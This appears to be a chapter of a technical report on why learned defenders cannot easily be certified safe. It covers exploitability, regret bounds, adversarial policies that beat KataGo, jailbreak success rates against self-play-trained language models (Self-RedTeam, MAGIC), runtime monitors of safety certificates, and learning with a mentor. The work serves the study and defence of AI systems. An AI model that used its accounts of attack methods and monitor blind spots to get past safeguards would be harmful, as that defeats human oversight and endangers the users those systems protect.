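Suppose a fixed attacker plays $n$ independent runs against a fixed defender and never causes a violation. If each run has probability $p$ of a violation, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$. This chance drops below 5% once $p$ exceeds about $3/n$, because $e^{-3}$ is about 0.05. The tester can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that $p$ is at most $3/n$.

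For 3,000 clean runs of 1,000 steps each, the limit is 0.1% per run. At five seconds a step, the test covers 174 days of simulated time. But if the rate really is 0.1%, the defender has only a 37% chance ($0.999^{1{,}000}$) of surviving 1,000 successive runs, which last 58 days. Supporting a 99% chance of surviving that long takes about 300,000 clean runs, and supporting the one-year target for the eight-machine network takes about 1.9 million.

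Even these figures hold only if someone resets the network after every 1,000 steps. Defender A from the first section, which always has its first violation at step 1,001, would pass all 3,000 runs. Real defenders can have similar weaknesses if an intruder lies dormant for a day, or if the network drifts into a state that no short run reaches. Longer runs would catch some of these failures, but a test of any fixed length can't cover states that come up only after it ends.

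The bound also applies only to the attacker in the test. Suppose the attacker can choose among 10,000 sequences of moves, and exactly one of them defeats the defender. If the test attacker picks at random in each run, the defender has a 74% chance of getting through 3,000 runs without a loss, even though an attacker who has found the right sequence would win every time.

### The best response and the minimax value

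To describe what a better attacker could achieve, let $J(\pi, \mu)$ be the defender's expected return when it plays policy $\pi$ and the attacker plays $\mu$. The minimax value is the highest return that the defender can guarantee,

$$V^* = \max_\pi \min_\mu J(\pi, \mu),$$

and the exploitability of a particular defender $\pi$ is

$$\text{expl}(\pi) = V^* - \min_\mu J(\pi, \mu).$$

The policy $\mu$ that achieves the minimum is the attacker's best response to $\pi$.

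For example, suppose a network has a database server and one other server. Each night the defender can inspect one server and the attacker attacks one, succeeding unless the defender is inspecting it. Let $J$ be minus the probability of a breach on a given night. A defender that picks a server by tossing a coin is breached with probability 1/2 whatever the attacker does, and no policy guarantees better, so $V^* = -1/2$. A defender that always inspects the database server is breached on only 10% of nights if the attacker chooses that server 90% of the time. But the best response is to attack the other server, which always succeeds, so this defender's exploitability is 1/2. If it inspects the database server 60% of the time, its exploitability is 0.1.

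A pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. In a two-player zero-sum game, a defender that plays its part of an equilibrium gets at least the game's value, $V^*$, against every attacker in the model, including those nobody has thought of. A defender with exploitability $e$ is guaranteed only $V^* - e$.

Neither guarantee means that the defender is safe. The coin-tossing defender has zero exploitability, but it has a 99.9% chance of being breached within ten nights. If $J$ is discounted, late failures get little weight, so a defender that is certain to fail eventually can also have an exploitability close to zero.

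Once the defender's policy is fixed, finding the best response is an ordinary decision problem for the attacker. A program can solve it exactly in the five-machine network, but not for a Go program, because Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions. A tester can instead train an attacker and see how well it does. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) points out that this gives a lower bound on exploitability. A successful attack proves that the defender is exploitable, but an unsuccessful one may only mean that the attacker was poorly trained.

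Many designers train the defender by self-play, in which it practises against a copy of itself or an attacker that learns alongside it. Some idealised forms of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium, and for games small enough to use tables instead of neural networks, the time this takes has known bounds. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) cites a method that gets within $\varepsilon$ of equilibrium after a number of episodes proportional to $S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ and $B$ are the numbers of actions available to the two players. The episodes have a fixed length, so this result is consistent with the theorem that lasting safety is not PAC-learnable.

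Deep self-play has no such bound. A learner that always trains to beat its latest version can cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. You can't detect this from its score against its current opponent. For the same reason, the shares of clean machines that Hsain and Almuhammadi measured in their five-machine network are results for two particular learners and may not hold against the best possible attacker.

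### Learning while the attacker adapts

A defender could also keep learning on the live network and adjust to whichever attacker it meets. Researchers measure such a learner by its regret, the total return it loses over $K$ episodes compared with some benchmark. An ambitious benchmark is the best fixed policy in hindsight, the single policy that would have done best against everything the attacker did.

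Tian and colleagues prove that this benchmark is out of reach in general. They assume that the defender sees the state and its own rewards but not the attacker's actions. For episodes of $H$ steps, they construct a game in which every learner has a regret of at least the order of

$$\min\{\sqrt{2^H K},\ K\}.$$

The regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of episodes $K$ until $K$ reaches about $2^H$. This threshold is about a million episodes for $H = 20$ and about $10^{30}$ for $H = 100$, the episode length in many cyber-defence experiments.

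The game is tiny, with at most two states at each step, two actions for the defender and four for the attacker. It works like a combination lock: the defender gets the reward only if its actions follow a fixed secret code of $H$ bits at every step. In each episode, the attacker scrambles the states at random, so the defender learns nothing about the code from seeing which state comes next. It finds out only at the end whether it followed the whole code correctly, and there are $2^H$ possible codes to try.

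The problem remains even when the defender sees the attacker's actions. In *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, Liu, Wang and Jin (2022) prove a lower bound of order $\min\{K, 2^H\}$ for a game with a constant number of states and actions. The attacker follows a fixed policy, but its choices depend on everything that has happened so far in the episode. It can therefore imitate a system with hidden states by picking each next observation with the probability that the hidden system would give it. The defender then has to learn a partially observable system, which can take exponentially many episodes.

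A second bound, of order $\min\{K, 2^H\}/H$, covers an attacker whose moves depend only on the current state and time step. The attacker picks one of $H$ such policies at random before each episode, and the defender does not know which.

The defender can do better if the attacker reveals its whole policy after each episode. The defender's regret against the best policy that depends only on the current state and time step then grows no faster than $\sqrt{H^4 S^2 A K}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $A$ now counts pairs of actions. But intruders do not reveal their policies, and a forensic investigation recovers at most the moves they made. Liu, Wang and Jin prove that low regret can require an infeasible amount of computation even when the policies are revealed.

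The minimax value $V^*$ remains an attainable benchmark. Tian and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret against $V^*$ over $K$ episodes grows at most as $K^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors and terms that depend on the game. The bound does not depend on how many actions the attacker has, which is useful for a defender that cannot list them. The bound on the average shortfall per episode falls as $K^{-1/3}$, so reducing it tenfold takes about a thousand times as many episodes.

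A defender can therefore learn to do about as well as the game allows against the worst attacker, but it cannot always learn to take full advantage of a weaker one. That limitation matters little for safety. A bigger problem is that total regret can keep growing forever. After a million episodes, $K^{2/3}$ is 10,000, and some of that regret may come from safety violations. The algorithm also assumes that the defender sees the true state and that every episode starts afresh, so it is better suited to practice in a simulator than to a live network, where a single data leak is permanent.

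### What happened to the Go programs

Go is a good test of whether self-play leads to robust play. It is a zero-sum game with simple rules, both players see the whole board, and the best programs are far stronger than any human. In 2022, Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play and searches possible continuations before each move.

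The attackers trained by playing games against a frozen copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. During search, an attacker used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the attacker improved.

The first attacker was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and trained a new attacker. This attacker got KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, then captured the whole group. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% when KataGo examined 10 million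 positions per move. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

Both attackers beat KataGo by exploiting specific mistakes that it never learned to avoid through self-play. They are not better Go players than KataGo, since both lose to human amateurs. The ring attack also worked on other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out.

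KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the training games from positions that arise in the attack. The updated networks defended well against the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether this and two other defences would hold against new attackers. The table includes an earlier result by Wang and colleagues for the May 2023 network. The search column gives the number of positions the defended program examined per move.

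| Defended program | New attacker's method | Search | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring | 512 | 81% |

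In the new "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gave up two stones and then could not recapture because of a rule against repeating positions, although its training had included this rule. The developer added positions from this attack and the latest ring attack to the training in February 2024, but the May 2024 network still lost to another version of the ring attack.

The last two rows concern a defence that Tseng and colleagues designed themselves. They alternated between training an attacker against the latest defender and training the defender against the latest attacker. With enough search, the final defender won most games against all the earlier attackers. But the two attackers in the table succeeded with 26% and less than 5% of the computing power used for the defender. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, but ring attacks beat that program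 too.

The defences did make attacks harder. The long ring lost much of its effect when the defender searched more, and no new attacker matched the original 97% at high levels of search. This might be enough for a game with a limited number of rounds, but a network defender faces attackers who can keep trying. If each attempt has a 42% chance of success and the attempts are independent, there is a 99.6% chance that at least one of the first ten succeeds. Tseng and colleagues' defenders typically lost a few per cent of games even to the attackers they had trained against. An attacker with a 2% chance per attempt has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

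The experiment also shows how a weak test can make a defender look strong. Three of the attackers in the nine rounds did poorly against the defenders they were meant to beat, but the final attacker beat those same defenders, even at high levels of search. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the three earlier attackers had got stuck during training.

In these results, which cover 2022 to mid-2024, superhuman average play and repeated patching were not enough to make a Go program robust, even though the setting favours the defender. The results do not prove that a robust Go program is impossible. A company network is harder to defend because the defender cannot see the whole network and attackers have many more kinds of move.

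### Defenders of simulated networks

In cyber defence, even non-adaptive attackers have caused problems when they differed from the attackers used in training. In *Beyond CAGE*, Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022) studied six learned defenders they had entered in the public competition for which CAGE 2 was built. The defenders had trained against two scripted attackers. One starts with information about the network and goes straight to the most important server, while the other explores each part of the network before moving on.

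Wolk and colleagues first altered the network. In one version, they swapped the identities of four user machines, which changed their operating systems and the routes an intruder discovers from them. In another, they swapped two servers. In a third, they added routes from user machines to servers without changing the machines. The table shows four of the six defenders. Each score is the sum of the average results for games of 30, 50 and 100 steps against both attackers, and a perfect score is 0.

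| Defender | Original network | User machines exchanged | Servers exchanged | Routes added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among 37 networks | −57 | −166 | −172 | −71 |
| One network, trained in stages | −70 | −132 | −132 | −88 |
| One network, tuned settings | −73 | −95 | −166 | −74 |
| Two networks, for action and target | −120 | −177 | −256 | −117 |

The defender that took second place in the competition had the largest relative drop in performance when the user machines swapped places. Each part of a defender's input refers to a particular machine, so a defender can learn that "machine 3" needs a certain decoy without learning why. After the swap, that decoy no longer fits. Wolk and colleagues consider added routes the most realistic of the three changes, because owners usually know their machines but not every path between them. Most of the defenders still performed fairly well when routes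 were added.

The researchers then changed the exploring attacker so that it could attack machines it already controlled. This wastes moves, and a simple rule-based defender did about 10% better against the new attacker. Five of the six learned defenders did worse, by 11% to 65%. The new attacker also tried to retake machines it had lost, which the original rarely did, so the learned defenders had little practice at stopping it. They still did far better than the rule-based defender, losing 25 to 42 points while it lost 175. But the new attacker was clumsy, and Wolk and colleagues note that an untested strategy might work even better against these defenders.

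The training reward also affects how a defender handles attacks. Bates and colleagues compared detailed rewards, which combine penalties for many events and actions, with sparse rewards, which depend on only a few outcomes. One sparse reward gave the defender $+1$ at each step when the attacker controlled no machines and $-1$ when it controlled all of them. In a simple simulator with chains of 2 to 50 machines, defenders trained with this reward had an average of 2.0 compromised machines, compared with 6.2 for those trained with the simulator's detailed reward.

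The order of moves made a large difference. With 50 machines and the attacker always moving first each step, all 25 training runs with that sparse reward found the best possible policy, averaging 0.9 compromised machines. When the order varied, so that the attacker could sometimes move twice in a row, the average rose to 18, even though the defenders had trained under those conditions. The best of the 25 runs, however, averaged 0.94. The same training method can therefore produce an excellent defender or a very poor one, so testing one trained network doesn't show how well the next one will perform.

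In a version of CAGE 2, a defender trained with the sparse reward for keeping the network clean had slightly fewer compromised machines on average than one trained with the standard detailed reward (1.29 against 1.41). In the worst 5% of cases, however, it had more (3.11 against 2.02). The attacker also disrupted the most important server 0.28 times per 100-step episode under the sparse reward and 0.03 times under the standard one. Bates and colleagues prefer the sparse reward because the attacker gained high-level access to far fewer machines under it. An owner who cares most about the most important server should prefer the standard reward, although even its rate would mean about five disruptions a day at five seconds a step.

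Bates and colleagues used a fixed attacker in each simulator and say their study does not cover adaptive attackers. So neither of these two studies measures exploitability.

### Self-play for language models

Developers of language models have gone further in training defenders against adaptive attackers. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The model rewrites harmful and harmless requests to mislead the defender, then answers them as the defender. A separate model judges whether each answer is harmful and whether the defender refused, and these judgments are used to train the model in both roles. The harmless requests prevent the defender from winning by refusing everything.

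The accompanying theorem states that at a Nash equilibrium, the defender gives a safe response to every possible request. It assumes that a harmful answer earns the defender $-1$, a safe answer earns at least 0, and a refusal is always safe. If some request led to a harmful answer, the attacker could send only that request, and the defender would earn $-1$. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, so the two policies would not be an equilibrium.

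This argument treats the defender's answer to each request as fixed, but language models usually generate text partly at random. Suppose a safe, helpful answer to a certain request earns 0.5, a harmful one earns $-1$, and the defender gives a harmful answer a third of the time. Its average reward for that request is $-1/3 + (2/3)(0.5) = 0$. If the value of the game is also 0, the attacker gains nothing by sending this request. If the attacker never sends it, improving the answer would not raise the defender's reward. The equilibrium therefore guarantees only a non-negative average reward for each request.

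*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap with a stricter equilibrium, called subgame perfect, which requires the defender's answer to be the best possible for every request, including those the attacker never sends. Every answer the defender gives with positive probability must then earn the highest available reward. Since refusing earns at least 0, no such answer can be harmful. The method also trains the attacker and the defender as separate models, because one model playing both roles has to learn opposite goals with the same weights.

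Both theorems rely on a safe action that is always available, which is refusing the request. A program that refuses every request would be safe without training, so the hard part is being useful as well. A network defender usually has no equivalent of refusing. Both theorems also define safety by the judge's scores, so they do not cover harmful answers that the judge misses.

More importantly, neither theorem shows that training reaches an equilibrium. Liu, Jiang and colleagues say so, and Wen and colleagues write that computing their equilibrium exactly is generally intractable for large language models. The test results show how far the trained models are from the theorems' conclusion. The next table gives the attack success rates that Wen and colleagues measured for one 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

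| Type of attack | Before training | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of disguised requests | 70% | 44% | 20% |
| Another model refines each request | 44% | 32% | 25% |
| Most successful automated method tested | 75% | 67% | 55% |
| Planned conversations, up to ten approaches | 95% | 90% | 85% |

Both methods help against every type of attack, but the improvement is much larger for the fixed set than for the planned conversations. The rows use different requests and scoring rules, so they can't be compared precisely. The last row counts an attack as successful if any of ten approaches works. For MAGIC, a single approach worked 43% of the time. The ten-approach figure is higher and more relevant to a defender that must last, because an attacker can try again.

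Liu, Jiang and colleagues found a similar gap. Late in training, their defender gave harmless answers to nearly all of its training opponent's requests, but attacks using planned conversations still succeeded in 62% to 80% of cases against the three trained Qwen models. Wen and colleagues describe the contest between their two models as gradually stabilising and reaching an equilibrium. The Go experiments suggest that such a contest could also stabilise because the attacker has got stuck. Since outside attackers still succeeded, the trained defender, at least, had not reached the safe equilibrium in the theorem.

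### Making the test harder

To estimate exploitability, a tester should freeze the defender and train new attackers against it from several different starting points. Tseng and colleagues found the gift attack by starting from an early version of an attacker that had not yet learned the ring method. The new attackers should have unlimited queries to a copy of the defender, since an intruder may steal or buy one. They should also get repeated attempts and runs much longer than those in training.

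If none of the new attackers wins in 3,000 runs, the $3/n$ bound applies to each of them separately, but not to attackers that nobody trained. Tseng and colleagues suggest measuring robustness by how much computing power it takes to train an attacker. Owners can use this figure to compare defenders and to decide whether an attack is worth its cost to a likely intruder. The figure is only an upper limit on the computing power needed, because someone may find an attack that takes less. The same computing power may also become cheaper during the defender's life.

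## Keeping the guarantee valid after deployment

A proof that a defender is safe indefinitely applies only to one system, one list of attacker actions and one set of network weights. If any of these changes, the proof is still correct but no longer applies to the deployed defender.

If the owner of the eight-machine network adds a file server, the winning region, the certificate and the test results do not cover the new network, because they all describe the old one. Replacement hardware can have the same effect if it reboots more slowly than the modeled hardware. A newly discovered exploit gives the attacker an action for which nobody checked the certificate's inequality. Retraining changes the policy, so it invalidates any proof about the trained neural network, even if the weights change only slightly. A shield's proof does not depend on the weights, so it remains valid after retraining,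 but not after the attacker gains a new action.

The guarantee stays valid after changes that only take options away from the attacker. If the owner removes a link or closes a vulnerability, the inequality still holds for every remaining action. Proofs with fewer assumptions also stay valid longer. In the five-machine network, the argument for isolating the backup server does not depend on the links, so it still holds if a link is added.

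Some threats to the assumptions are beyond anyone's control. *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* gives the example of cosmic rays, which can flip bits in a computer's memory. There is a tiny probability that they flip exactly the bits that would make a well-designed agent behave dangerously, so nobody can claim lifetime safety with probability 1. One commenter replies that failure still isn't certain, because the universe may not last long enough and the agent may become harder to mislead as it gathers data. In the terms used earlier, the commenter is arguing that the hazards may have a finite sum.

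### Monitoring the certificate

An operator can compare the hardware, software and weights with the versions that the proof covers, but an increase in the attacker's capability is harder to notice. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) test for this in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* by tracking the certificate $B$ while the system runs. The monitor observes one stream of states and computes how much $B$ changes between observations. A single rise does not prove a violation, because the supermartingale inequality limits only the expected change, so the monitor has to accumulate evidence.

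It does so by placing imaginary bets that the inequality is false. Let $c$ be the average rise per step that the certificate allows, which is 0 for a guarantee covering all time. Let $m_t$ be a limit, known before the step, on how far the change in $B$ can fall below $c$. The score for step $t$ is

$$w_t = \frac{B(s_{t+1}) - B(s_t) - c}{m_t},$$

which is never below $-1$. The monitor starts with capital $K_0 = 1$. Before each step, it stakes a fraction $f_t$ of its capital, between 0 and 1, using only past observations. Its capital then becomes

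$$K_{t+1} = K_t(1 + f_t w_t).$$

While the inequality holds, the expected score is at most 0, so no betting strategy can make the capital grow on average. The capital is therefore a non-negative supermartingale, and the argument that bounded the risk of a violation also bounds the risk of a false alarm. The probability that the capital ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the monitor raises an alarm when its capital reaches 20.

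This bound covers the whole life of the monitor, however often it checks. An ordinary test with a 5% error rate, repeated every day on fresh data, would have a 99% chance of at least one false alarm within 90 days. If the certificate has several inequalities, the operator can run one monitor for each and divide $\delta$ among them.

An intruder starts 12 moves from the customer records and gets closer with probability 0.4 at each step. With the certificate $(2/3)^d$, the score is 1.5 when the intruder gets closer and $-1$ when the defender pushes it back, so the expected score is $0.4 \times 1.5 - 0.6 = 0$. If a new exploit raises the intruder's success rate to 0.5, the intruder is certain to reach the records eventually, even though the certificate put the risk at no more than 0.77%. A monitor that always stakes one sixth of its capital multiplies it by 1.25 after each advance and by 5/6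 after each retreat. It raises the alarm before the breach unless the intruder arrives within 38 steps (just over three minutes at five seconds a step), which has a probability of about 5%.

One sixth is the best stake for this particular change, but a real monitor has no advance information about the change. Giacobbe and colleagues therefore choose stakes by predicting the next score from past ones. They compare monitors that weight all past scores equally, favour recent scores, or favour scores from states near the current one. The monitor also keeps some capital in reserve for new bets, so that losses during a long trouble-free period do not leave it with too little capital to react.

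The table shows the number of runs, out of 50, in which each monitor raised an alarm after the system changed. The median delay, in observations, is in parentheses where at least half of the runs led to an alarm.

| Change | Observations where the inequality fails | Equal weights | Recent scores | Nearby states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 8% heating loss | 25% | 0 | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Building, 12% heating loss | 38% | 0 | 0 | 50 (732) |
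| Tanks, burst probability 0.35 | 5.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 11% | 0 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
| Linear controller, 5% weaker | 100% | 19 | 12 | 16 |
| Linear controller, 20% weaker | 100% | 50 (2,241) | 50 (1,349) | 50 (2,264) |

In the building and the tanks, the inequality fails in some regions but holds on average along the run, so a monitor that averages over the whole run misses these failures. With learned controllers and certificates under changed dynamics, the nearby-state monitor raised an alarm in 43% of runs, while the other two did so in about 11%.

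Small changes can go unnoticed for a very long time. If the expected score is at least $\varepsilon$ and no score exceeds 1, Giacobbe and colleagues prove that a suitable strategy raises an alarm with probability at least $1-\gamma$ within

$$\frac{8}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta\rho\gamma}$$

observations, where $\rho$ is the strategy's capital when the problem begins and $\gamma$ here is the chance of missing it. With $\rho = 1$ and $\delta = \gamma = 0.05$, an expected score of 0.1 takes at most about 4,800 observations, or 6.7 hours at five seconds each. An expected score of 0.01 takes up to 28 days.

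To keep the risk below 1% for a year, the earlier certificate with a starting score of 1 could tolerate an average rise of only 0.0000014 per step. If $m_t$ is about 1, the formula gives an upper limit of nearly four million years for detecting a rise of that size. Detection could be faster, but a monitor is clearly better at catching a large change in the attacker's abilities than at confirming the tiny error rates that a long guarantee requires.

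The monitor must be able to compute the certificate $B$, but a network defender's monitor can't do this from alerts if $B$ depends on where the intruder is hiding. The operator would need a certificate based on what the defender can observe, or would have to wait for a forensic investigation. Even if the monitor raises no alarm, the certificate could still fail in states that the system has not visited.

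### Repair after an alarm

Giacobbe and colleagues leave repair to future work, but the proofs in earlier sections show what it would require. The defender first needs a fallback that does not depend on the failed assumption. In the five-machine network, the fallback could be to isolate the backup server and fix destroyed machines. Engineers then correct the model, for example by raising the exploit's success rate from 0.4 to 0.5, and look for a new policy and certificate. The training loop between learner and verifier can start from the old certificate, but the new one has to pass every check.

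A new certificate does not restore the original guarantee if the system is already in a bad state. Suppose the alarm comes when the intruder is three moves from the records, and the engineers restore the defender's original success rate of 0.6. The new certificate then bounds the risk at $(2/3)^3$, or 30%, compared with 0.77% when the intruder is 12 moves away. To restore the original guarantee, the operator also has to drive the intruder back or remove it.

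Attackers who can easily cause alarms could use the fallback to deny service to users, as with the port scan that takes a website offline. The 5% false-alarm bound does not cover this, because an attacker who breaks the inequality causes a true alarm.

### Renewing the guarantee within a risk budget

Since assumptions go out of date, an owner can certify the defender for a limited period, check the assumptions at the end, and then certify it for the next. But as shown earlier, repeating a 99% guarantee every year gives only a 37% guarantee of staying safe for a century. To keep the total risk bounded, the owner needs to count the risk accepted in earlier periods when certifying the next one.

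For period $k$, let $p_k$ bound the probability of a violation while the assumptions hold. Let $q_k$ bound the probability that an assumption fails during the period and nobody notices before it causes a violation. Adding up the bounds gives

$$\Pr(\text{a violation ever occurs}) \le \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}(p_k + q_k).$$

The periods need not be independent. If the owner accepts a total risk of 1%, the risk allowed in year $k$ can be $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ per cent, which adds up to exactly 1% over all time. This allows 0.61% in the first year, 0.0061% in the tenth and 0.000061% in the hundredth. Giacobbe and colleagues suggest the same sequence for dividing the monitor's capital among new bets, so that some always remains.

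Shrinking the risk allowed each year can keep the total within a fixed limit indefinitely, but on an inverse-square schedule the defender would have to be 100 times safer in its tenth year than in its first, and 10,000 times safer in its hundredth. A fixed service life is more realistic. An owner who plans to replace the whole system after ten years can allow a 0.1% risk of failure each year and keep the total within 1%. The owner must still count the risk from past years even if nothing went wrong, since dropping it would turn the limit on total risk back into a yearly limit.

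Renewing a certificate with $c = 0$ uses none of the budget if its assumptions still hold, because its original bound already covers all later periods. Replacing the certificate after a change does use some of the budget, because the new certificate has its own bound from the system's current state. Frequent changes to the network therefore use up the budget even if every new proof is correct.

The term $q_k$ is hard to determine. A cryptographic checksum can show that nobody has altered the network's weights, and an inventory can reveal an extra machine, but no calculation gives the probability that an intruder has an exploit nobody else knows about. The owner has to estimate that probability from experience, and for most company networks it is probably much larger than $p_k$.

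### Why trial and error cannot be safe

A defender that keeps learning on the live network changes its own policy, so a proof about its weights would constantly have to be redone. The defender may also have to try an action to learn its effect. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the danger of this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which an agent must choose between two actions without knowing which one leads to high reward forever and which to low reward forever.

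The defender can't learn from a mistake, because it gets no second try. As with the environments $M_1$ and $M_2$, no policy can be close to optimal in both versions of the problem. In that example the data might never show a rare exit, whereas here the observation that would distinguish the two versions may itself be the catastrophe.

Many learning algorithms nevertheless have guarantees of low regret. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) explains that most of these guarantees either assume an environment without traps or divide time into episodes and ignore the effects of traps entered in earlier episodes. Under the second approach, an agent already in Hell has no further regret, since every action there is equally bad. Kosoy points out that algorithms with this kind of guarantee eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring.

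The designer has to supply the missing information some other way, such as through a shield's model or by letting the agent ask someone who knows.

### Learning with a mentor

In 2024, Plaut and colleagues set out a basic model in which payoffs are chances of avoiding catastrophe and multiply over time. At each step, the agent sees an input and either picks an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in practice one sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

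Regret is the mentor's product of payoffs minus the agent's. The goal is for both the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as the task's number of steps, $T$, grows. The usual goal in online learning, an average regret that approaches zero, is too weak here for the same reason that other long-run averages are.

The agent also needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalisation: if $\mu_t(x, y)$ is the payoff of action $y$ for input $x$, and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, then

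$$|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

So an answer for a similar input $x'$ is nearly as safe as the right answer for $x$.

The first result is that, even with this assumption, the worst-case regret of any algorithm goes to 1 if the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor a question goes to zero. The agent is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe where the mentor would certainly have avoided one. This is true even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows all of them in advance.

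The proof divides the inputs into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe throughout, and the other is safe at the edges but slightly dangerous in the middle. Because both are safe at the edges, the safe action can differ from one section to the next without breaking local generalisation, and an answer about one section gives no information about the others.

For example, with a million steps, 10,000 sections and $L = 1$, a wrong action adds at most a 0.005% chance of catastrophe, and 0.0025% on average. If the agent asks 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections remain unexplored. It guesses wrong on about 450,000 steps, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about $e^{-11.25}$, or 1 in 77,000.

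The positive result adds the assumption that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. For two actions, there are two versions of this condition:

- The class has a finite VC dimension, and the inputs are not too concentrated on any small region. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of answers.
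- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension, and the inputs may be arbitrary. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best learner by choosing inputs one at a time.

The class of defender policies that isolate a machine when its alert score exceeds some fixed threshold has a VC dimension of only 1. Its Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an opponent can always pick a score inside the range where the learner is still uncertain. Plaut and colleagues show that the problem is still solvable for at least some classes of this kind, but have no general result for arbitrary inputs and a finite VC dimension.

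The algorithm keeps a weight for each policy in a finite approximation of the class, and lowers the weight of policies that disagree with the mentor. It occasionally queries the mentor at random to update these weights. It also queries the mentor before taking an action if the current input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor chose that action. The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the distance rule limits how dangerous each one can be.

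The threshold for "too far" depends on $T$, so the owner must tell the algorithm in advance how long the task will last. If the task has no end date, the owner can keep restarting the algorithm, making each period twice as long as the last. The regret bound falls as a power of $T$, up to a logarithmic factor, so the bounds for all the periods add up to a finite total. If the mentor never fails, the owner can make the total risk as small as they like by choosing a long enough first period. This is one of the few ways to limit total risk over all time while still learning, but it depends on every assumption holding forever.

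### Learning to do well in irreversible environments

The 2024 model includes no reward other than survival. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended it to Markov decision processes with infinitely many states, irreversible actions and no resets. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state, with each following its own path. An agent that goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven therefore earns less than the mentor at every later step.

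The main step in the proof shows that an algorithm with a small enough chance of catastrophe in the first model also earns nearly as much as the mentor in the second. If its total additive regret in the first model is at most $R$, it loses at most $(T+1)R$ in reward. Both the lost reward and the number of questions then grow no faster than

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)},$$

up to logarithms and constants, where $n$ is the number of dimensions in the agent's description of a state.

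For $n = 1$ the exponent is 3/4, and for $n = 10$ it is 21/22. Both are below 1, so the share of steps with questions approaches zero. The table shows how quickly this happens, assuming one decision every five seconds and all constants set to 1. The last row treats a CAGE 2 defender's 52-bit observation as 52 dimensions.

| Dimensions | Exponent | Steps with questions, one year | Steps with questions, one century |
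|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 2% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 21/22 | 49% | 40% |
| 52 | 105/106 | 86% | 83% |

Reducing the share tenfold takes 10,000 times as many steps for $n = 1$ and $10^{22}$ times as many for $n = 10$. The exponent comes from the number of questions needed to cover an $n$-dimensional space. Plaut and colleagues suggest that a set of examples collected before deployment could substantially reduce the number of questions. They assume that the agent sees the full state and measures distances between states perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations.

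### Using beliefs to decide when to ask

Kosoy's agent decides when to defer to an advisor without using a measure of similarity. It starts with $N$ hypotheses, each describing how the environment works and how the advisor behaves, and discards those whose probability falls below a threshold. At regular intervals, it picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take that action. If so, it lets the advisor act instead.

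The advisor must never take an action that reduces the best achievable long-run value, and must take a long-run optimal action with at least some small probability in every state. The agent can then become much better than the advisor. As the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1, the agent's regret, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls as $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, and the number of delegated actions grows as $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. A task that is effectively 10,000 times as long therefore needs about ten times as many delegated actions.

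The regret bound also contains a factor of $N^{3/2}$. With 100 hypotheses, and ignoring the remaining factors, the bound falls to 1% only when $1-\gamma$ is about $10^{-20}$. The result also assumes finitely many states, and the designer must set the algorithm's parameters for one discount factor in advance.

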